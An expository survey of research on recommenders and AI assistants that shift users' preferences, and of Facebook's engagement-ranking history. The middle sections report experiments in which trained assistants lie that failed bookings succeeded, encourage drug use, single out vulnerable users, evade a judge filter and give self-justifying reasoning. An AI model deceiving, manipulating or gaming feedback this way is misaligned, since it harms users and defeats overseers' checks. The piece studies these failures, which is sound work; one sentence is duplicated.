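A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can optimise long-term engagement directly, without an outer process to select for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking such a system before release. A company would use its records of past recommendations and users' choices to train a model of how users' preferences change, then simulate how they would change under the new system.

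The company also needs to decide which preference shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they trust somewhat, instead of trying to define good shifts. The first is the user's initial tastes, and the second is the tastes the user would have developed if a program had picked items at random. The researchers then ask how much someone with those tastes would have valued what the system actually showed.

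They tested this on simulated users who drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The table gives the results when the systems could train on these users directly.

| Value of what the system showed | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
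| By their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement by serving content that the same users, with their original tastes, would have found worthless. The penalised system did far better on the last two rows, as expected, because its training rewarded all three rows equally. The experiment's contribution is an estimate of how much engagement the penalty sacrifices. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term system, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily.

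The same penalty would narrowly favour A in the ten-day example if random recommendations left users' tastes alone. B earns 6.7 clicks from users whose tastes it has changed, but would have earned only 4.0 from their original tastes, so it scores 6.7 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 14.7, against 15.0 for A. Whether random recommendations would leave tastes alone depends on how many items there are to choose from. A random program with thousands of items would hardly ever show B, but one with only two would show it half the time. Most users' tastes would then change within days, and the metric would count that change as natural.

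A real company can't see users' preferences, so it would have to rely on its model of users. In the simulation, a model trained only on past choices ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the score of the one that shifted tastes. It estimated a combined score of 7.17 for an unpenalised system trained on simulated interactions, when the true score was 3.36. The method also needs a correct account of how people choose given their preferences, though it tolerated some error in that account. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive, and they say that not every real setting will be like that.

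Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a political version of the problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call user tampering "learnable" if influencing a user's opinions could raise the system's reward. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect opinions. Applying this definition doesn't require judging whether the new opinions are worse.

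Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click articles from their own, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this effect on studies of social media users but simplify it a great deal.

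The Q-learning system developed a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it inferred the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, even though few users clicked them. It then switched to articles from the user's own side, which users clicked more often. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, but mostly left centrists alone because it couldn't polarise them. It also used the strategy on types of user that were not in its training.

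A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the best-performing one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarising strategy even though a safer one did about as well. The result is also partly reassuring, since tampering brought the system little extra reward. But the comparison is imperfect because the crude policy also polarises some users by chance during its random phase.

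 The comparison isn't clean, though, because the crude policy also polarises some users by chance during its random phase.

### Removing the incentive

Researchers also look for such incentives before any training by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram allows an incentive to control something, such as a user's opinions, exactly when the arrows lead from the system's decision through that thing to the system's reward. "Allows" means that at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create the incentive.

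The remedy that follows from the rule is to break the path. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. In the ten-day example, B would then earn 0.4 a day however much it changed the user, so A would have the higher total, 5.0 to 4.0. The separate model has to predict what the original user would click, without picking up the effects of earlier posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that it would also go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

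Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. The system then gets credit only for effects on its reward that don't depend on changing the delicate part. In their example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on it, and the robot could push them into the river. If training treats the person's position as delicate, it calculates the reward for the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing earns nothing and the robot takes the long path. But if the robot knocks the person into the river by accident, it will then take the short path.

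A recommender with no incentive to change users' preferences can still change them by accident. In the simulated news service, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but let the system build loyalty. Interests still drifted, though more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, in the ten-day example, if a one-day learner shows B once by accident, the user will click B with probability 0.7 the next day, and the learner will stick with B without any incentive to change tastes. Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if their preferences are fairly stable under influence that isn't aimed at changing them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, since people already face pressure from many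 directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram contains a path from its decision through the outcome to its reward. The absence of such a path therefore rules out intent in this formal sense, but finding one doesn't establish intent.

### When a well-meaning designer gets it wrong

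Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that engagement would mislead even a company that only wanted its users to be happy. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item its interest survives with probability q. Each item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. This gives two formulas for an average visit:

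items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the overrun, when the impulsive self keeps going after the reflective self has had enough. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

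| Version of the feed | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only visit length would approve of both the second and third versions, though one doubles the benefit to the user and the other removes most of it. If the company keeps making the feed harder to put down, visits keep getting longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts. If only p changes, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user no better off than staying away.

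Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge. The model implies that companies need information beyond what they collect during a visit to find that point, not that they should ignore engagement.

The model assumes that items don't build on one another and that users correctly judge in advance how much a visit will benefit them. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. This is a value judgement, and it won't always be right. For example, someone who plans to watch philosophy lectures but watches cat videos instead may have been wrong to think they wanted the lectures.

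### Buyers, rival platforms and creators

Economists have asked when better data helps consumers and when it lets companies exploit them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time, at a price. Users learn about quality from bad experiences, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning they seem fine for a while. One of the paper's examples is a mobile game with beautiful graphics and easy early levels.

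Suppose that out of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are plainly bad and 25 are glossy, meaning that they are bad but seem good at first. If a user has tried a product for long enough to rule out that it is plainly bad, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 67%. But a platform with data from similar users can recognise the glossy products and go on selling them to people who reasonably think they are probably good.

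Whether the platform does this depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, steering users to better products is more profitable, and the platform's extra knowledge benefits everyone. If it lasts, the platform profits at users' expense, and adding more products makes users even worse off because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from. By this logic, an AI assistant's advice would be riskier on pensions, where mistakes take years to surface, than on recipes, where they surface at once.

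The result relies on users not realising what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is realistic, but add that users who did realise could treat any offer other than the product they currently think best as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its extra knowledge, which would protect users from glossy products but also stop the platform from steering them to better ones.

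In Ichihashi and Kim's *Addictive Platforms* (2022), more competition makes services worse if attention is scarce, because each platform tries to take attention from its rivals. Each platform in the model chooses how addictive to make its service, and consumers then choose which platforms to join and how to divide their attention. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but people who have joined want to give it more of their attention. Limits on use can make platforms less addictive and consumers better off, presumably because a platform gains less from being addictive when people can't give it more time. These results hold under particular conditions and rest on the assumption that platforms can trade quality for attention.

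Creators also respond to ranking formulas. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, it got misleading thumbnails. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) treats this as a game in which creators compete for shares of a fixed pool of attention. It assumes that the recommender and the users stay the same, and that creators can adjust exactly how the recommender represents their work. The paper describes the second assumption as probably its least realistic. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024), creators compete over how much people engage with their work rather than how many people see it.

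*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can put effort into both quality and tricks. Ranking by engagement rewards both, so the model predicts that the two tend to occur together, and data from Twitter fit this. In some cases users would be better off with random recommendations. Making tricks harder can even lower the average quality of what people consume. Once creators have adapted, ranking by quality would also produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does, so a company that could measure quality would have a selfish reason to rank by it.

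### How large the incentive is

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives. In the ten-day example, B beats A only if users later click it with a probability above about 0.51. At 0.45, B gets 4.45 clicks over the ten days and A gets 5.0, so a ten-day learner would pick A, even though B still changes people's tastes and the diagram has the same arrows.

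Even when influencing users would increase later engagement, a system can learn to do it only if it can detect the effect. Suppose that users engage with 1% of recommendations and that a certain kind of post raises this to 1.01% the following week. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting the difference would take about 15 million recommendations in each of two groups. Nobody sees that many posts, so no system could learn this from one person's history. But a large platform could detect the effect by comparing two versions of its feed across all its users, and so could a company comparing two versions of an AI assistant, provided it has enough users.

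Measuring the effect in real people is harder than modelling it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Simulations can't supply that figure, because researchers have to choose the size of the effect before running them.

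## Training experiments with simulated users

The recommenders in the formal models chose among a few kinds of item, and the researchers had set in advance how each kind affected users. An AI assistant can write anything, so researchers have to train one to find out what it will do to get a good rating. Training it on real people would expose them to whatever it learned, so experimenters often have other AI models play the users.

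For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and rewarded it for pleasing simulated users.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually needs comparisons between two replies, but ordinary users see one reply and may rate it thumbs up or thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, can learn from these single ratings. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

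For each rated reply, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply is under the model in training than under a fixed reference copy. It also estimates z, the average of this quantity across the model's replies, which serves as the reference point. Training then tries to increase these values:

value of a liked reply = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r − z))

value of a disliked reply = 1 / (1 + e^−β(z − r))

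Training makes liked replies more probable and disliked ones less probable. Williams and colleagues set β, which controls how quickly the returns diminish, to 0.1. At that setting, raising r − z from 0 to 10 increases the value of a liked reply from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 40 to 50 adds only 0.01. Training therefore does little to further raise the probability of replies that it has already made much more probable.

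In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, and a second model predicted how the user would rate its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the bottom-rated sixteenth thumbs down, so 160 conversations supplied ten examples of each. They trained the assistant on these examples with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

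Nobody told the assistant to manipulate users, and it could find better-rated replies only by chance, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. This happened partly because the top sixteenth always counts as thumbs up. Even when most replies in a round are sensible, training therefore reinforces some that are slightly more indulgent than usual, and the next round builds on them.

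### What the assistant learned in four settings

The researchers used about 130,000 opening situations written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average rating in each setting before and after training there. In the therapy setting, the ratings come from users who wanted support for a harmful urge.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
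| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Not hearing about errors | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on risky actions | Feeling good, including after taking the risk | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Agreement with their ideology | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In the therapy-talk conversations, users described temptations such as gambling, theft or drugs. A chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained assistant called it a great idea. It also encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to sell medicine from the pharmacy, and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

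In the booking setting, the assistant tried to reserve a flight, hotel, event or restaurant, and the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, in one case inventing an anniversary dinner at a rooftop restaurant. Sometimes it questioned whether the user wanted to go, or ignored the failure and asked for more details.

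In one setting, simulated users asked for advice on risky actions they were undecided about, such as smoking or skipping medication. After the assistant replied, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead. Users who went ahead reported enjoying it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to take the risk. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug wouldn't make much difference. This setting comes closest to the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues analysed, because the assistant could raise its score by influencing what the user did.

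The assistant often agreed with users' political views before this training. Afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views, and told one user that violence was the only way to achieve real change.

Some habits carried over to settings the assistant had not trained in. After training only on risky actions, it consistently lied about bookings, and its average booking rating rose from 2.91 to 7.68. Training on politics had no such effect, and the booking rating afterwards was 2.46. Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

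Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" because the assistant mostly exploited how users gave ratings rather than changing what they wanted. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the slow preference shifts in the formal models, but it shows that an assistant can learn to deceive users without any long-term objective.

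### When one user in fifty rewards harm

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction probably don't want it to encourage the addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded support for the harmful urge, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those an assistant with a memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot's guidance and the others as independent.

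Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while treating everyone else appropriately. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The assistant offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more often when they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

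The average ratings help explain why such a small group was enough. An assistant trained only with gameable users received 8.61 from them but 1.42 from the others, while the original model received 4.30 and 6.79. If an assistant couldn't tell users apart, indulging everyone would raise its average rating only if more than about 55% of them were gameable. An assistant that can tell them apart can raise its average by indulging only the gameable ones, however rare they are.

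Training with 2% gameable users raised their ratings from 4.30 to 6.50 and other users' ratings from 6.79 to 7.14. The average across all users rose from about 6.74 to 7.13, so a company that watched only that average would have approved of the result. Almost nine tenths of the increase came from the 98% of users who were getting good advice.

The assistant learned to target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In further tests, half the users were gameable. In one of these, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned even faster. This suggests that it didn't need to understand vulnerability and only needed a clue that predicted what each user would reward. It made more mistakes when there were no notes and the clues were subtle or appeared only in the user's second message. In that case, about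 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with other users.

In an earlier version of the paper, Williams and colleagues (2024) compare this personalisation to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but ordinary-looking feedback created this one, and its trigger was a description of the user.

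### Why tests and safeguards missed it

The researchers gave the trained assistants three standard tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how far its feedback on a poem, argument or piece of maths depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. In the third, a model completes each of 400 sentences 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

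| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, all gameable, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

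The tests detected some problematic behaviour in the therapy and politics assistants when every user was gameable. But the assistant that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original model, and the one that encouraged risky actions scored better. None of the test questions involved a failed booking or a user dependent on the chatbot, so they never triggered these behaviours.

For the safety data row, the researchers mixed in examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between pairs of replies, and from a similar safety dataset. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. But they improved all three test scores, so the safeguard backfired by making the assistant look safer than the original model while it still encouraged drug use.

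The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version clearly worked better than the others.

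In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. After failing to get a film festival pass, for example, it remarked that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested watching a short film first. The user had already raised subtitles as a worry, so the reply reads like ordinary advice. The judge missed such cases even though it could see the error and its instructions classed hiding one as deceptive. In a talk on the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll called this a game of whack-a-mole, because removing one behaviour leaves the incentive in place.

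The filter failed in a different way in the therapy talk and politics experiments. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful after training only on borderline examples that the judge had let through. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss a consistent tendency across thousands of them.

Reading the assistant's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. The researchers asked an assistant trained with 10% gameable users to write down its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test where, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Some of the reasoning described a plan to exploit the user's dependence, which looks like intent in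 the sense of planning how to affect an objective. Williams and colleagues are cautious about this because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also repeatedly pressed the assistant in the prompt to explain its motives.

### Did the researchers build users to reward bad behaviour?

The experimenters largely built the reward for harmful replies into the setup. The instructions for rating one gameable user stated that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The rating instructions for the booking setting stated that the user "doesn't like errors", and the assistant's own instructions pointed out that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. The booking tool never worked, and risky actions always turned out to be enjoyable. Krueger and colleagues similarly built their simulated readers to become more interested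 in whatever they saw.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and they say that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real use. They also say the result was not guaranteed, since the most rewarding replies often contradicted the model's safety training. I find this persuasive up to a point, because although the ratings were assumed, the experiments did show how quickly training overcame the model's earlier habits.

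The researchers mainly reply that only a small minority of real users would have to rate this way. Some people enjoy having their views confirmed, many give a rating before the consequences arrive, and nobody can rate an action they can't see. The researchers also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual evaluator who will rate it.

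The argument about a small minority depends on how well an assistant can recognise those users. In the 2% experiment, the notes identified gameable users almost perfectly, and those users consistently rewarded harm. Suppose instead that only 30% of the people whose notes describe them as dependent would reward harmful support. Based on the ratings above, indulging this group would get an average rating of about 3.6, compared with 6.0 for the original model's replies, so training should favour sensible advice. The danger is greatest if real profiles or conversations can identify groups in which most people reward harm, and the experiment doesn't establish whether they can.

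The simulated raters also differ from people in ways that the reply does not address. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the assistant and the rater, so some of the assistant's responses may have exploited quirks of that model. Simulated customers also rate the assistant before dinner, when they have not yet had a chance to discover that it lied about booking a table. If a company trained on whether real customers came back a month later, this lie would probably count against the assistant. Measuring over a longer period can therefore remove one incentive to deceive, although in the formal models it can add an incentive to change what users want.

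### Do real ratings reward agreement?

Records of real people's choices can test part of the assumption. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed the HH-RLHF data. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic reply over a correct one.

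However, a user's claim often deserves agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to assess both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim was valid. It examined the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment collections. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users who compared two models' replies on a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The last column gives the gap between "more agreeable" and "less agreeable" when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

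| Preferred reply was | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often where it was appropriate. The important exception comes from real users in Chatbot Arena, who preferred agreement more strongly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter than when they were right about a fact (+14.2 points). That resembles the therapy setting more than the booking one. Users may not have chosen the replies for their agreement, since the two replies usually came from different models and may have differed in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train an assistant on the votes to see what it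 would learn.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how even a slight preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough. In a hypothetical example, raters choose an agreeing reply over an equally good candid one 55% of the time. By the usual formula, the agreeing reply then scores about 0.2 higher. In standard training with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the best strategy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/penalty weight). With a weight of 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time ends up agreeing about 88% of the time. OpenAI similarly blamed too much weight on short-term feedback for the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025.

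Preference training doesn't always have this effect, and it may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On a test of whether advice flatters users or accepts their framing, scores rose from 41–53% before instruction tuning to 74–84% after it. Preference training then changed them by no more than about 4 points.

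This is good evidence against blaming sycophancy in general on what raters like. It also shifts some responsibility to the developers who choose the example answers. But it is weaker evidence about training on user feedback, because the three open models learned from fixed collections of comparisons. The assistant in the simulated therapy sessions got new ratings on its latest replies in every round, so small increases in indulgence could accumulate.

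### Training for warmth, sales and votes

Developers can also make an assistant more agreeable without using ratings, by giving it a friendlier manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained models on replies rewritten in a warmer style. The rewrites were meant to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. The models still became less accurate and more sycophantic, and false statements in the rewritten replies are an unlikely explanation. Perhaps people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and the models had learned that association from earlier training text.

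A company may also have an AI judge score replies for qualities such as empathy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down such values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values. The researchers had chosen 20 values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A careless description of a prosocial quality can therefore produce sycophancy, though asking for such a quality doesn't always do so.

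They found a larger effect without any further training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. This makes the notes in the therapy experiment look less artificial, because ordinary models already agree more when given such information. Agreeing more is still a much milder change than encouraging one group of users to take drugs.

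The same problem can arise when the reward is a sale or a vote. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In the marketing task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14.0%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. In the social media task, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deceptive claims and disinformation increased even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

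The increases in deception are relative, so their importance depends on how common deception was before training. A rise of 188.6% would take disinformation from one post in 100 to about three, or from 20 to about 58. The results also don't show that deception caused the gains in customers or votes, since training may have changed the messages in other ways that audiences liked. Researchers could test this by removing the false claims from the winning messages and checking whether those messages still won.

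## What company records and court cases reveal

Researchers chose what to reward in the training experiments, but leaks, lawsuits and companies' own publications give some idea of what companies reward in practice. Outsiders can use these records to establish which numbers a company was trying to raise, what its staff knew about the side effects, and sometimes what it refused to give up to fix them. The records are much weaker evidence of how a product affected its users, and whoever released them usually had a motive for choosing them over others.

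### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. In January 2018, the company changed how it ranked its main feed. Its announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), said that posts would appear higher if Facebook predicted they would start conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

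Internal documents reveal that Facebook had a second motive, which was to keep users from leaving. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages to US regulators and Congress, and journalists obtained copies. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that staff feared users would eventually leave if engagement kept falling. In a training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. Facebook could act on both motives until they conflicted.

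Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave points to each kind of interaction. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the values from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

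A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. The company could multiply its 30 points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The points did not depend on whether people were being friendly, so a five-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value, and a quarrel of twenty such comments earned 180.

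Facebook settled on these values in a little over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would write. The value of a comment therefore depended partly on how much more Facebook expected people to post. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare without text still counted five times as much as a like.

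The change succeeded by the company's usual measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, people spent more time looking at their feeds. The two accounts may use different measures or cover different periods. According to the same note, the change also raised revenue, so the sacrifice Zuckerberg announced can't have cost the company much.

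Facebook's later adjustments are better evidence of its priorities than the announcement or the training video. In April 2018 it found that the new target was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed in more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase the number of visits, so it was judging "meaningful" interaction by whether it brought people back.

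### What Facebook's researchers found

In the summer of 2018 Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's divisive articles were spreading while its other work struggled. One BuzzFeed post about the faults of white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for writing it. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain.

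A Facebook researcher looked into it that November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This doesn't prove that the anger produced the clicks, because a provocative headline can attract both clicks and angry comments. Either way, publishers have a reason to write provocative headlines.

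Political parties told Facebook much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one party in Poland estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from 50% negative to 80% negative. The estimate is the party's own, and politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. But few parties would volunteer that they had become more negative if it weren't true.

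The best-known finding is about the weight Facebook gave the "angry" emoji, which *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces through the leaked documents. From 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes, while telling the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, which would have led the software to show them more of the same. Facebook cut all the reactions to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Managers at the last minute dropped a proposal to give the reactions different weights. Facebook cut them all to one and a half likes in 2020, and in September of that year it reduced "angry" to zero.

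The weight of five applied to "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" as well as "angry", which was the rarest of the reactions. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the Washington Post, which published the investigation, of misinforming readers with its headline. In a typical week users clicked "angry" 429 million times, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. At five points per reaction and one per like, "angry" earned about 2.1 billion points, "love" 55 billion and likes 63 billion, so "angry" made up less than 2% of the total for the three. But the angry clicks were concentrated on the worst posts, so the weight could greatly affect those posts while having very little effect on the feed as a whole.

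This fits what happened when Facebook removed the extra weight. Users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't change. By then the weight had apparently been doing harm without increasing engagement, so staff may have spent three years arguing about a trade-off that didn't exist. In the end, they considered how the decision would look to outsiders as well as how it would affect users. Metz quotes a July 2020 document showing that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable".

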